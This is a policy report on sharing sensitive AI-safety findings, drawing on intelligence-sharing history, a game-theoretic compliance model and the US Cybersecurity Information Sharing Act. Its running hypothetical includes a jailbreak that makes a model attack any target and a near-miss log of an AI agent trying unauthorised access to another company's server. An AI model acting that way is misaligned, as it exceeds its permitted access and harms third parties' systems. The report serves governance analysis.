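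| IEP | TLP colour: red; actions: "externally-visible-direct-actions"; resale: "must-not"; naming the provider: "must-not" | Take any action, within the limits on readers, resale and naming Calder | Commercial, regulatory and legal use |

The IEP's scale of actions is a poor fit for the jailbreak. Outsiders can detect Wexley's repair by trying the jailbreak and seeing it fail, so Calder would probably have to choose the most permissive level, which also allows Wexley to do everything else. The ban on resale covers only the unchanged text, and MacDonald and McKitrick expressly leave recipients free to sell information they derive from it. Calder can't add conditions in the description field either, because the specification forbids it.

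All three schemes come from a setting where the main danger is that an attacker will notice what the defenders know. Calder is also worried about how the recipient will use the text, so it needs a plain sentence next to the label, such as "Wexley may use this text only to test and repair its own models."

Machine-readable rules also have problems. The IEP specification's example of a complete policy uses a permitted action that isn't one of the five defined levels, so software that applied the rules strictly would reject it. Whoever builds the IEP into a sharing system decides whether breaking a policy has any consequences.

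### The Arar affair

The case of Maher Arar, the Canadian whom American officials sent to Syria, shows what can happen when agencies only assume what shared information may be used for. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Canadian and American agencies agreed to share information about terrorist threats promptly. Senior officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police, meant to keep their existing rules, including written caveats. But nobody wrote the arrangement down, and officers passed it on by word of mouth. By the time it reached the team investigating suspects in Ottawa, the team's managers believed that "caveats were down" and that everyone understood the information to be for intelligence purposes only.

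According to the Arar Commission's *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006), the team regarded Arar only as a possible witness. Yet it asked American customs officials to watch for him and his wife as "Islamic Extremist individuals" suspected of links to al-Qaeda, though it had no basis for that description. In April 2002 it gave the American agencies its entire investigative database on three compact discs, without checking the contents or attaching caveats.

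American officials detained Arar in New York that September. On 3 October the RCMP received a list of questions about him, which mentioned removal from the United States and law enforcement proceedings as possible purposes. The team replied the next day that it could not link him to al-Qaeda, and this time it attached a caveat. It did not extend the caveat to what it had already sent, or correct the false description. The Americans removed him four days after the reply.

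The Commission concluded that the American authorities very likely relied on RCMP information when they decided to detain and remove him. It could not be certain, because the United States declined to give evidence. It found no evidence that Canadian officials took part in the decisions. But it believed the missing caveats had increased the risk that the Americans would use the information in ways the RCMP would not accept. The Commission acknowledged that caveats rest on trust and that no court enforces them. It argued that people are still less likely to break an explicit written restriction, because doing so is hard to justify afterwards.

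The team's behaviour gives this argument mixed support. American agencies often attached caveats to the documents they sent, and when the team wanted to use American information to apply for search warrants in January 2002, it asked for permission first. But it also gave the Americans some documents from CSIS, Canada's intelligence service, without the consent that their caveats required.

The House of Commons of Canada's *List of Recommendations Arising from Factual Inquiry* records the Commission's recommendation that the RCMP never share information in a national security investigation without written caveats. IRPP's *Arar* reports that the government endorsed all of the inquiry's factual recommendations and compensated Arar. Even with a caveat, though, the description of Arar would have been false, and an American analyst who used it strictly for intelligence purposes would still have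 taken him for a suspected terrorist.

A serious AI incident would create the same kind of hurry. Calder's engineers might brief officials by telephone in the middle of the night and think about restrictions the next day. They can add a caveat in a minute or, if they forget, send one the next morning that covers everything they have already said.

### What two allies withheld in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, two close allies of the United States withheld intelligence because of how it might be used. Britain was concerned about a particular use. It has intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories and had long helped the US find boats suspected of carrying drugs so that the Coast Guard could stop them. In 2025 the US military began destroying such boats and killing the people on board. According to MNI's *CNN-UK Suspends Some Intel Sharing w/US Concerning LatAm Boat Strikes*, British officials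 feared that their information would help select targets. Bertrand (2025) reported for CNN, in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on these vessels because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Bertrand relied on unnamed sources, but Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* notes that the prime minister's office did not deny the report.

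Canada would keep working with the Coast Guard, but told the Americans that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes, according to CNN's sources as quoted in Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Canada thus relied on a purpose limitation instead of withholding intelligence as Britain did. This approach preserves the cooperation both countries valued, but it depends on the Coast Guard keeping the information away from the military, which Canada would find hard to check.

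The Dutch concern was broader. In October 2025 the heads of the civilian and military intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they were sharing less with the United States and deciding case by case. *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (DutchNews, 2025) quotes the civilian head, Erik Akerboom, as saying that they were alert to "the politicisation of intelligence and to human rights violations". Akerboom would not specify what they withheld. Two House Democrats, Himes and Castro (2025), wrote to the US Director of National Intelligence that the withheld material included intelligence on Russia. Neither director could rule out that the Americans were still receiving raw data about Dutch citizens.

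Withholding information did not stop the strikes that Britain objected to. The Irish Times' *US military kills two people in attack on boat in Pacific* (2026) reports one from August 2026. American officials told the New York Times that losing British information would not seriously undercut operations, according to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*, though they had an interest in saying so. Britain also did not distance itself completely from the campaign. Overton (2026), in *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*, cites defence ministry records showing that British personnel were aboard American warships in the region while it was under way. It is unclear whether Britain or the Netherlands has since resumed full sharing.

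### Use that nobody sees

The British government could watch the videos of the strikes that the Americans published, but it could not tell from a video whose intelligence had located the boat. Breaches of purpose limitation are generally harder to detect than unauthorized sharing. Passing on a document creates a copy that the originator may come across, whereas an official who makes a different decision because of a document may leave no evidence of having used it.

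Suppose Calder gives its near-miss log to the government's testing centre, and some months later the regulator inspects Calder's network controls, where the log shows a weakness. The regulator describes the inspection as routine. Say Calder had put the chance of misuse at 5%, that misuse would certainly have led to an inspection, and that there was a 10% chance of one this year even without misuse. Once the inspectors arrive, the chance that someone misused the log is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 34%. Calder has reason to be suspicious, but an innocent explanation is still almost twice as likely, so accusing the regulator would probably be a mistake. But if Calder never accuses anyone, people can break the restriction without penalty.

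The official may have acted in good faith, since someone who has read the log cannot forget it when choosing which company to inspect. The Japanese-Korean treaty requires recipients to return or destroy documents they no longer need, but people will still remember what they read. Similarly, Wexley engineers who have studied Calder's evaluation report will know roughly what Calder's next model can do when they plan their own, even if they sincerely try to ignore it.

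### How far the remedies go

An originator can begin by listing the permitted uses narrowly. "To warn operators of hospitals and power networks" excludes an inspection, a prosecution and most of Wexley's product planning, all of which "to improve AI safety" would cover. A narrow list helps the many recipients who want to comply, and prevents the misunderstanding that the Ottawa team had about its own information, but it doesn't help reveal a breach. It will also leave out legitimate uses that nobody foresaw, so the originator has to answer requests to add uses quickly.

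Written assurances commit the recipient before it receives anything. The American marking ORCON similarly requires consent before legal action. An assurance identifies who made the promise and makes it hard to claim later that the terms were unclear. It can't show whether the recipient kept the promise, and it is only as reliable as the people in charge of the recipient. After decades of close cooperation, the Dutch services became more cautious with their American counterparts, citing a change in how the United States was governed. A developer that accepts an assurance from a testing centre has to consider who will run the centre in two years.

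Audits provide limited evidence of how recipients use information. Under the Japanese-Korean treaty, each facility keeps a register of the people who may see the information, and security officials from one country may visit the other to check how it protects the information. The Egmont principles add feedback on use, but the recipient writes it. Registers and visits show who could read a document and how well the recipient guards it, but not what a reader was thinking.

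Purpose limits become much more useful if the recipient also keeps the wrong people away from the document. If the testing centre stores Calder's log where no inspector can open it, and records everyone who opens it, then a clean record is evidence that the inspection was innocent. If misuse would leave a trace in those records nine times out of ten, and Calder finds none after the inspection, the probability of misuse falls from 34% back to 5%. The records protect the regulator from false accusations as much as they protect Calder. The remaining risk is mostly conversation, because a colleague can describe the log to an inspector without opening any file.

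Sharing less is the only remedy that doesn't depend on how the recipient behaves. It also has the biggest drawback, because it prevents good uses along with bad ones. When Britain stopped reporting boats, the Coast Guard lost that help too. Sharing less also can't take back what the recipient already has, and it puts little pressure on a recipient with other sources. Colombia, which also announced a halt over the strikes, had more leverage than Britain. According to figures from a member of Congress quoted in The Week, Colombia supplied about 85% of the actionable intelligence that the American anti-drug task force for the region used from January 2024 to June 2025.

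A tear line can limit use as well as onward sharing. Calder's log contains the technical steps of the near miss and messages among the engineers about who had noticed the weak control and when. The testing centre needs the steps to check whether other developers' agents could do the same, while a prosecutor would mainly want the messages. Calder can share the steps for a short list of permitted uses and withhold the messages, unless a law requires it to disclose them. The centre may reasonably object that it can't learn why the control stayed weak without knowing who ignored it.

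## Why partners keep to restrictions that no court enforces

Courts rarely enforce a government's promises about shared intelligence. The treaty between Japan and South Korea provides only for consultation, and the assurances that one service gives another are usually secret. As far as anyone can tell, recipients still follow most restrictions. One explanation is that a stronger partner supervises them. Another is that they want to continue receiving intelligence. This second explanation is simple enough to write as a formula, which helps show where it would fail for AI.

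### Defection and supervision

Walsh (2007) argues in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* that states that share intelligence have to weigh the benefits against the danger that a partner will cheat, which political scientists call defection. A sender defects by fabricating intelligence, withholding it or exaggerating how good its sources are. A recipient defects by passing intelligence to a third party, on purpose or because one of its officials secretly works for someone else. Walsh says little about recipients who keep the information to themselves but use it for the wrong purpose, which is the misuse Calder fears most from its government.

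In many kinds of cooperation, a partner that cheats gets a bad reputation and others avoid it. Walsh explains that this works badly in intelligence sharing, because a state that publicly accuses its partner has to reveal something about what it shared, and because the secrecy around intelligence services makes cheating hard to notice.

Walsh argues that hierarchy keeps partners to these restrictions. The weaker state lets the stronger one interpret the agreement and supervise the weaker state's work, and it accepts punishment for breaches without retaliating. In return it gets intelligence, money or protection. This arrangement burdens both sides, so it makes sense only if sharing is valuable and a defection would do serious harm.

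West Germany is his main example. Reinhard Gehlen had run German army intelligence on the eastern front, and after the Second World War the United States wanted the intelligence he could collect on Soviet forces. It did not trust his staff, some of whom had been Nazis and might be open to blackmail. So the CIA helped pay for Gehlen's organisation, placed its own people in every department, received all the reports and insisted on knowing who the employees were. American army intelligence also watched the organisation in secret. The United States considered Britain much less likely to defect and asked only for common security procedures, limits on who could read shared material, and American staff at listening posts on British territory.

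Even the German arrangement missed a great deal. Heinz Felfe, a Soviet agent, joined Gehlen's organisation in 1951 and rose to lead its counter-intelligence work against the Soviet Union. The organisation had become West Germany's foreign intelligence service, and he was still working there, when police arrested him in 1961.

Full control is also rare. The Dutch security service took considerable sums from the CIA early in the Cold War but still turned down some of its requests (Tuinier, Brocades Zaalberg and Rietjens, 2022, *The Social Ties that Bind*). In a review of Walsh's later book, *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, Webb (2010) notes that the United States is not always the dominant partner, because it sometimes badly needs information that only a few others can supply.

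Hierarchy would do little for Calder because it protects the stronger party, and in AI the party most afraid of misuse is often the weaker one. A government could place inspectors inside Calder, but Calder could hardly place an employee in every department of the government's testing centre. Wexley would refuse to admit a Calder employee too, since anyone who could check how it used Calder's jailbreak could also see its product plans.

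### When obeying pays

A simple repeated game shows how wanting to keep receiving findings can lead a recipient to follow restrictions even when nobody supervises it. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real relationship.

In each period the originator sends findings worth *v* to the recipient. The recipient can obey the restrictions or break them, and it gains an extra *g* from each misuse. The originator catches each misuse with probability *p*, and if it catches one, it stops sharing for good. The recipient values a benefit in the next period at *d* times the same benefit today, where *d* is between 0 and 1. This factor is low if the recipient is impatient, or if the relationship may soon end for some other reason.

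A recipient caught today loses *v* in every later period. Seen from today, that loss is worth

*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *d·v*/(1 − *d*)

The recipient suffers the loss only if the originator catches it, so the expected cost of one misuse is *p* times this amount. It complies if the gain is no larger than the expected cost:

*g* ≤ *p·d·v*/(1 − *d*)

The same condition applies to a recipient that plans to cheat every time. Until someone catches it, it faces the same choice in each period, so if a single misuse is not worthwhile, neither is a series of them.

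| Value of findings per period (*v*) | Discount factor (*d*) | Chance of being caught (*p*) | Largest gain the recipient will give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

A patient recipient with a 50% chance of being caught will keep to the restrictions as long as misuse would gain it no more than four and a half periods' worth of findings. If the originator catches only one misuse in five, that limit falls in proportion, to 1.8 periods. Breaches of purpose limitation are harder to detect than unauthorised sharing, so they are also harder to deter.

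A shorter future weakens the recipient's incentive to comply even more. In the last row, detection is as good as in the first, but the recipient will cheat for a gain worth less than one period's findings. If *d* reflected only the chance that the relationship survives each period, the relationship would last ten periods on average at 0.9 and two and a half at 0.6.

Doubling *v* doubles the limit, so the formula also suggests that sharing very little with a partner can be riskier, per finding, than sharing a lot. A recipient that gets one report a year has little to lose by misusing it.

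### When sharing pays

The originator gains if the findings prevent harm, for example because hospitals prepare for an attack, and if the recipient sends something useful back. It should share if the expected value of these benefits exceeds the chance of misuse multiplied by the loss that misuse would cause. Calder estimated a 5% chance that its government would misuse the near-miss log. If Calder's loss from misuse would be 100, sharing the log makes sense only if the expected benefit is more than 5. A tear line reduces the loss, and a good record of compliance reduces the chance of misuse.

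Stopping sharing would also deprive the originator of the arrangement's benefits, which weakens its threat to stop. After a breach, the originator will probably think another is more likely, but the benefits may still outweigh the risk. A recipient that knows this can expect the originator to keep sharing, especially if the originator depends heavily on the recipient.

### Bodies that keep secrets

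An originator can sometimes reduce the risk by giving a finding to a body that protects it, instead of to everyone who might act on it. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* examines how international organisations protect such information. In what it calls a disclosure dilemma, a state would gain from revealing secret evidence that somebody broke an international rule, but wide disclosure would let others adapt in ways that hurt the state. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned what Germany could see and sent people back to destroy the graves.

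The United States had long argued with the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia over classified evidence. After the tribunal adopted rules for protecting confidential information, the United States supplied intelligence that helped it indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. Carnegie and Carson find that almost half of international organisations have some procedure for handling sensitive information.

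In an earlier draft of their theory, Carnegie and Carson break the work of such a body into three steps. The body receives the secret and restricts access to it, has its experts check whether it is true, and publishes the conclusion without the sensitive details. The check matters because few people are convinced by an interested party's conclusion without evidence. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its companies' input costs, so nobody could tell whether it was protecting trade secrets or hiding a breach of the rules. A developer that says its model is safe but won't show the tests puts its audience in the same position.

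These bodies do not have to be leakproof. A staff member at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states to get into some of its systems by cyber espionage, but kept using them because everyone else was still shut out. Interviewees generally described leaks as rare, though people who run a confidential system have reason to say so.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) also provides some statistical support. It examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Part of that fall could be due to the wider inspection powers the agency gained after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991.

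A body that collects from many originators also has more to lose than an ordinary recipient. Suppose five originators each supply it with findings worth 10 per period, and all five stop if it betrays any of them. With *d* at 0.9 and a one-in-five chance of detection, the limit rises from 18 to 90. This requires the victim to tell the others. An AI developer could probably do so more easily than an intelligence service, since "Wexley broke our terms" reveals very little about the jailbreak.

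The theory fits reports about a rival's AI model much better than reports about a developer's own failures. The states that Carnegie and Carson describe want to disclose evidence because it incriminates someone else or clears their own name. Calder would have a similar motive if it found a dangerous flaw in a rival's model. Its near-miss log incriminates Calder, so secrecy would make handing it over less damaging without giving Calder much reason to do so. Carnegie and Carson also warn that states with a confidential channel can choose which secrets to supply in order to influence whom the organisation investigates. Developers would be doing the same if they reported only each other's failures.

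### Who could punish whom

The United States' response to South Korea in 2026 looks like the discipline Walsh describes. In March South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, publicly named Kusong as the site of a North Korean uranium enrichment plant. Neither government had officially acknowledged it. The United States treated this as a leak of shared intelligence and told Seoul in early April that it would restrict the satellite intelligence it shared, as Teo (2026) reports in *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains*. In June it also had South Korea's intelligence service excluded from a meeting with Japan on North Korean hacking. South Korea could not easily retaliate, because it relies heavily on American surveillance of the North.

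The punishment was limited. *Experts see no quick fix for Korea-US intelligence rift* (Park, 2026) reports that, according to South Korea's intelligence service, cooperation continued on missiles, conventional forces and cybersecurity. A presidential official said that most of the restrictions were gone by 7 December (IANS, *US intelligence sharing with South Korea nearly back to normal*, 2026). In November the president had nominated replacements for Chung and the head of the intelligence service. A South Korean newspaper reported that this had helped, but the president's office denied it.

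There may also have been no breach. Chung says he used public sources and first named Kusong in July 2025, when he was still an ordinary lawmaker (Park 2026, *Unification minister rejects blame for US alliance tensions*). If Chung is right, the United States punished a partner that had kept its promise. Such mistakes weaken the incentive to comply, because obeying no longer guarantees the flow of information. Suppose the originator in the illustration catches half of all misuses but also wrongly cuts off an innocent recipient one time in ten. The limit then drops from 45 to about 19, almost as far as if detection had fallen to one in five. An originator that punishes on weak evidence can therefore lose much of what it gains by watching for misuse.

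In May 2017 the more powerful partner, the United States, was accused of misusing shared intelligence. President Trump had told Russia's foreign minister and ambassador about an Islamic State plot to hide bombs in laptops. Newspapers reported that the information came from an ally, which they later identified as Israel, that had not agreed to its release. Trump's national security adviser said that the president had revealed no sources or methods. Israel could have withheld intelligence, but it received billions of dollars a year in American military aid and a great deal of American intelligence. Later that month its defence minister said that Israel had made a specific correction to the arrangements and that cooperation was closer than ever.

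In the game, a recipient is a single decision-maker, but in this case it was not. Any benefit from impressing the Russians went to the president, whereas losing Israeli intelligence would have hurt mainly the agencies and later presidents. The agencies had strong reasons to respect the restriction but could not make the president respect it. Calder's government could easily have the same problem if the testing centre valued Calder's reports and a minister wanted publicity.

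Detection was also unusual. Israel might never have learned of the conversation from the two governments that took part. The public learned of it because American officials leaked it to reporters.

Punishments in these cases were partial or temporary, and Byman likewise found that cooperation resumed after nearly every breach he examined. The limit of 45 in the illustration assumes that the originator stops sharing for good. If it stops for only two periods, a recipient caught misusing a finding loses 9 + 8.1 = 17.1. With a 50% chance of being caught, the recipient will resist only temptations worth up to about 8.6. Either the temptations in real alliances are usually small, or something besides the threat of losing intelligence leads partners to keep to the restrictions.

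Governments also cut off intelligence for reasons unrelated to misuse. In August 2019 South Korea announced that it would let its intelligence treaty with Japan lapse. Japan had tightened controls on exports to South Korea after a quarrel over Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour, but neither side accused the other of mishandling intelligence. The United States, which is allied to both and relies on their cooperation against North Korea, pressed Seoul to stay. South Korea suspended its withdrawal on 22 November, hours before the treaty would have expired, and in return Japan agreed to talks about the export controls. Walsh would expect a dominant partner to hold such an arrangement together, and the United States did, but it took three months and a concession from Japan.

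In March 2025 the United States stopped giving intelligence to Ukraine for about a week, after a public argument between their presidents at the White House. It wanted to push Ukraine towards negotiations with Russia, and it resumed sharing once Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Ukraine could do almost nothing in reply. Newspapers also reported that Washington had told Britain and other allies not to pass American intelligence on to Ukraine. If those reports were right, the United States used originator control to make the pause effective. The allies disagreed with the pause but had strong reasons to obey, because each received far more from the United States than it could have given Ukraine by breaking the restriction. France, which has its own satellites, said it would continue to supply its own intelligence.

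A government that imposes cut-offs like these may overlook how they affect the recipient's behavior. A recipient that could lose the flow of information next month, however well it behaves, has less reason to behave well now, which lowers *d* in the game. By contrast, the Dutch and British services that held back intelligence in 2025 were reacting to how a recipient might use it, which gives a recipient a reason to behave better.

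### What intelligence history leaves open

Almost everything known about intelligence-sharing relationships comes from quarrels, leaks and old archives. A service that respects the restrictions on a report makes no news, and neither does one that misuses the report without anyone noticing. The known cases therefore cannot show how often recipients comply, and they overrepresent the misuse that was easiest to detect.

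The effect of the rules is also hard to separate from that of common interests. Allies that fear the same enemy seldom want to do what the restrictions forbid, so *g* is small and almost any rule would appear to work. Webb thinks shared interests matter most between nations, and notes that Walsh found only mixed support for his own hypotheses. *Trust (in) NATO* (Ballast 2017) lists conditions for sharing that include a common view of the threat, mutual trust and a clear benefit, but not penalties.

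But a common enemy cannot be the whole explanation. In *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation*, Bock (2012) compared Britain's wartime intelligence relationships with the Soviet Union and the United States. All three countries were fighting Germany, but Britain shared much more deeply with the Americans. Bock found that the partners' political systems explained this difference better than Walsh's hierarchy did, because democracies recognised each other as trustworthy. The comparison covers only two cases from one war, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

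Tuinier and colleagues put more weight on reputation, personal contact and shared professional standards, which they say include the third-party rule itself. They describe Belgium's reaction in 2013 to the news that Britain's signals intelligence agency had broken into the network of the Belgian telephone company Belgacom. The Belgian oversight committee said it was no longer clear which services were friendly. The military intelligence service answered that isolation would be the wrong response and that cooperation had to continue. This can be read as trust surviving a betrayal, or as a small country calculating that it could not do without Britain. The facts fit both readings, which is a common difficulty with this literature.

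If recipients keep to restrictions because they calculate that it is in their interest, AI developers should invest in detecting misuse and in keeping the exchange valuable. If professional ties are the reason, developers should let their safety engineers meet often and stay in their posts for years. Both approaches require few enough resources that developers can adopt them without first settling which explanation is right.

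### Few players, strong temptations

Some of the conditions that help intelligence alliances also exist in AI. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and few governments have centres that can test them. These companies and centres deal with each other repeatedly, because every new model brings new findings. A developer that breaks a restriction will probably want something from the same people within months.

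Calder and Wexley are more tempted to misuse what they share than British and American intelligence services are, because the two companies compete for the same customers. Information about the other's next model could be worth more to either company than a year of shared jailbreaks. Purpose breaches between companies are also at least as hard to detect as those between governments.

A partner also has little reason to protect a relationship that it expects to benefit from only briefly. This can happen when a developer is running out of money, expects a takeover, or expects to pull so far ahead that it will no longer need its competitors' findings. Formal models of AI races examine the last possibility. A developer in any of these positions may look like a reliable partner until shortly before it cheats. Ministers and agency heads also change, and new ones may not feel bound by promises their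 predecessors made.

Calder's leverage differs by recipient. Calder and Wexley can each punish the other by ending the exchange, so both have something to lose. Calder has much less leverage over its own government, because if Calder refused voluntary tests, a legislature could make them compulsory. The allied government has no power over Calder and wants future warnings, so it may be the easiest of the three to hold to a promise, provided Calder is willing to stop sending warnings.

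Calder could keep Wexley's temptation small by sharing in instalments. Suppose Calder would catch one misuse in five, as in the second row of the table, so that Wexley resists any gain up to 18. Ten jailbreaks worth 3 each to a cheat would be unsafe to send all at once, because together they are worth 30, but each is well within the limit if sent separately. Wexley could still save up all ten and use them against Calder's model on the same day. Calder can prevent that by fixing its model against each jailbreak before sending the next.

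## Laws that limit what a government may do with what it is told

If a testing centre promises not to use Calder's near-miss log against Calder, the promise binds only that centre, and perhaps only until it gets a new director. A legislature can make the same promise for the whole government by passing a law. Unlike caveats between intelligence services, the law binds every agency until the legislature changes it, and a company facing an enforcement action can argue in court that the regulator had no right to rely on the report.

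The most relevant example is the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress passed it to encourage companies to tell the government and each other about attacks on computer systems. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act protects "cyber threat indicators", such as an attack method or a security flaw, and "defensive measures" against them. Lawyers often call the Act CISA 2015, which is easily confused with CISA, the agency in the Department of Homeland Security that runs the main exchange for this information.

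### What the Act allows and forbids

Under the text in the U.S. Code, federal agencies may use what companies give them "solely for" these purposes:

1. protecting computer systems and the information on them
2. identifying a cyber threat, its source or a security flaw
3. responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
4. dealing with serious threats to children
5. preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from the threats in point 3, as well as fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets

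The fraud offences in the last item include the main federal hacking crime. Calder's log shows its agent trying to reach another company's server, so a prosecutor who suspected Calder of hacking could use the log without breaking the Act. The danger to Calder is small, because a conviction would require proof of intent and the firewall stopped the attempt. Still, the list permits use by criminal investigators, who are among the readers Calder fears.

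Regulators face tighter limits, because federal, state, tribal and local governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities. The ban expressly includes enforcement actions. The main exception lets an agency with specific authority over cybersecurity use the information when it writes or implements regulations. If ten companies report the same weakness, the agency may respond with a rule that binds all ten, but it may not fine one of them for lawful conduct that company reported. Because the ban covers only "lawful" activities, a regulator could argue that it does not apply when a report describes a violation, but the regulator's action would still have to fit one of the five purposes.

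Agencies must also refuse public-records requests for the information. Sharing a document does not waive a company's trade-secret protection or any legal privilege. Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. That protection covers only the sharing, so a company damaged by Calder's agent could still sue over the damage. The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes, but not prices, costs or future plans.

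To get these protections, a company has to remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. It also generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process to keep the liability shield when it sends something to the government by email or web form. Calder would more naturally email its jailbreak to CAISSI, in the Commerce Department. It would then probably lose the shield, though the limits on government use would still apply.

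A company that shares with the government also gives up most of its originator control. The Department must pass indicators on to six other departments and offices, including Justice, Defense and Commerce, and may send them to the rest of the government. When one private company shares an indicator with another, however, the recipient must obey any lawful restriction the sender has placed on sharing or using it, according to the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2018). If the jailbreak counts as an indicator, the Act would therefore require Wexley to follow Calder's instruction to use it only to test and repair its own models.

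The Act requires audits, and sanctions for officials who knowingly and wilfully break its rules. Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, the inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, must review every two years whether agencies used the information appropriately and count how often prosecutors relied on it. The Act doesn't expressly let a company sue an agency for misuse. It also doesn't make misuse much easier to detect, so it mainly makes the consequences of being caught more serious.

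### Whether the Act would cover Calder's findings

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that artificial intelligence is "not specifically addressed in the act", so Calder's lawyers would have to fit each finding into definitions that Congress wrote in 2015. The act defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" one of several things, four of which matter here.

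| What the information describes | Evaluation report | Jailbreak | Near-miss log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a flaw | The attack steps, but not the scores | Probably the whole text | The steps the agent took |
| A security vulnerability | Any flaws the model found in real software | The weakness in the model's safeguards, if they count as a security control | The weak control in the test network |
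| Actual or potential harm from an incident | Nothing, since the attack was simulated | Only harm from actual use | The harm the attempt could have caused |
| Any other attribute of a cyber threat | Perhaps the conclusion that the model can do most of an attack | Perhaps which models it works on | Perhaps what the agent was trying to achieve |

Whether the jailbreak qualifies depends mostly on the meaning of "security control", which the Act defines as a control that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information. Calder's jailbreak makes the model attack any target the user names, so the safeguard it defeats protects information systems, even if they belong to other people. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for growing a dangerous virus is different, because the safeguard it defeats protects people from disease. Calder could argue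 that any jailbreak damages the integrity of the model, which is itself part of an information system. But the Act excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service, which covers much chatbot jailbreaking.

The evaluation report fits the Act less well. The Act defines a cyber threat as an "action" that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm a system, but a test score describes what someone could do in future. The definitions least clearly cover the general warning that attacks are about to become easier, which is the part that would benefit hospitals most. An evaluation of biological capabilities would almost certainly get no protection.

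The technical part of the near-miss log probably meets the definition, because the definition doesn't require a human attacker and nobody had authorised the agent to approach the other company's server. But the engineers' messages, which a prosecutor would want most, probably don't meet it, because they aren't necessary to describe the threat.

The Act also would not protect Calder for sending any of the three documents abroad, including to the allied government, because its definition of "non-Federal entity" excludes foreign powers. Congress could extend the definitions when it renews the Act. One option the Congressional Research Service lists is more general language that could accommodate later technologies. Naming model evaluations and safeguards would help Calder more than adding a general reference to AI, because the present definitions would still tie that reference to attacks on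 computer systems.

### Lapses and short renewals

Congress originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025, as the U.S. Code's *Effective period* (2019) records, and did not renew it in time. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists the protections that expired, including the liability shield, the antitrust exemption and the limits on regulatory use. On 12 November, the U.S. Congress' *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs* (2026) restored government funding and revived the protections until 30 January 2026. They lapsed again for several days before another spending act extended them on 3 February to the end of September.

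The third extension came early, when President Trump signed a stopgap funding bill on 2 September, according to *Trump signs bill funding the government through December* (Williams, 2026). The bill text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the Act's end date to 11 December 2026. The Act was therefore still in force in the second week of December, but due to expire within days. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again.

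A dispute over speech, which has little to do with sharing, is blocking a longer renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035. The Trump administration has also asked for a renewal lasting several years. Paul is due to give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, which may end the standoff.

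Information that a company shared while the Act was in force stays protected after the Act expires. The February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that kept sharing in October 2025 were therefore protected, but they could not have known at the time that they would be. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to plan long-term lawful sharing. Any AI statute with an end date should copy the clause that preserves protection for earlier submissions. Without it, Calder would have to guess, before sending a log, whether Congress would renew the law.

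### Whether protection produces sharing

The government's main channel under the Act is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes indicators between participants' computers in real time. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) shows how much use of the service has varied.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
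|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The Act was in force in all of these years, and for most of them its end date was far off. Legal protection therefore can't explain why participation grew until 2020 and then fell by half within a year. The inspector general blames weak outreach by CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. Volume collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. The Record quotes the inspector general's earlier report as attributing the agency's withdrawal to "unspecified security concerns".

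The recovery in 2024 relied on just as narrow a base. One private cybersecurity platform that joined in March supplied 89% of what went to the public collection and 83% of what went to the federal one. If it left, the total would fall by more than 8 million. There were 87 non-federal participants, the group the Act was meant to reassure, compared with 252 in 2020.

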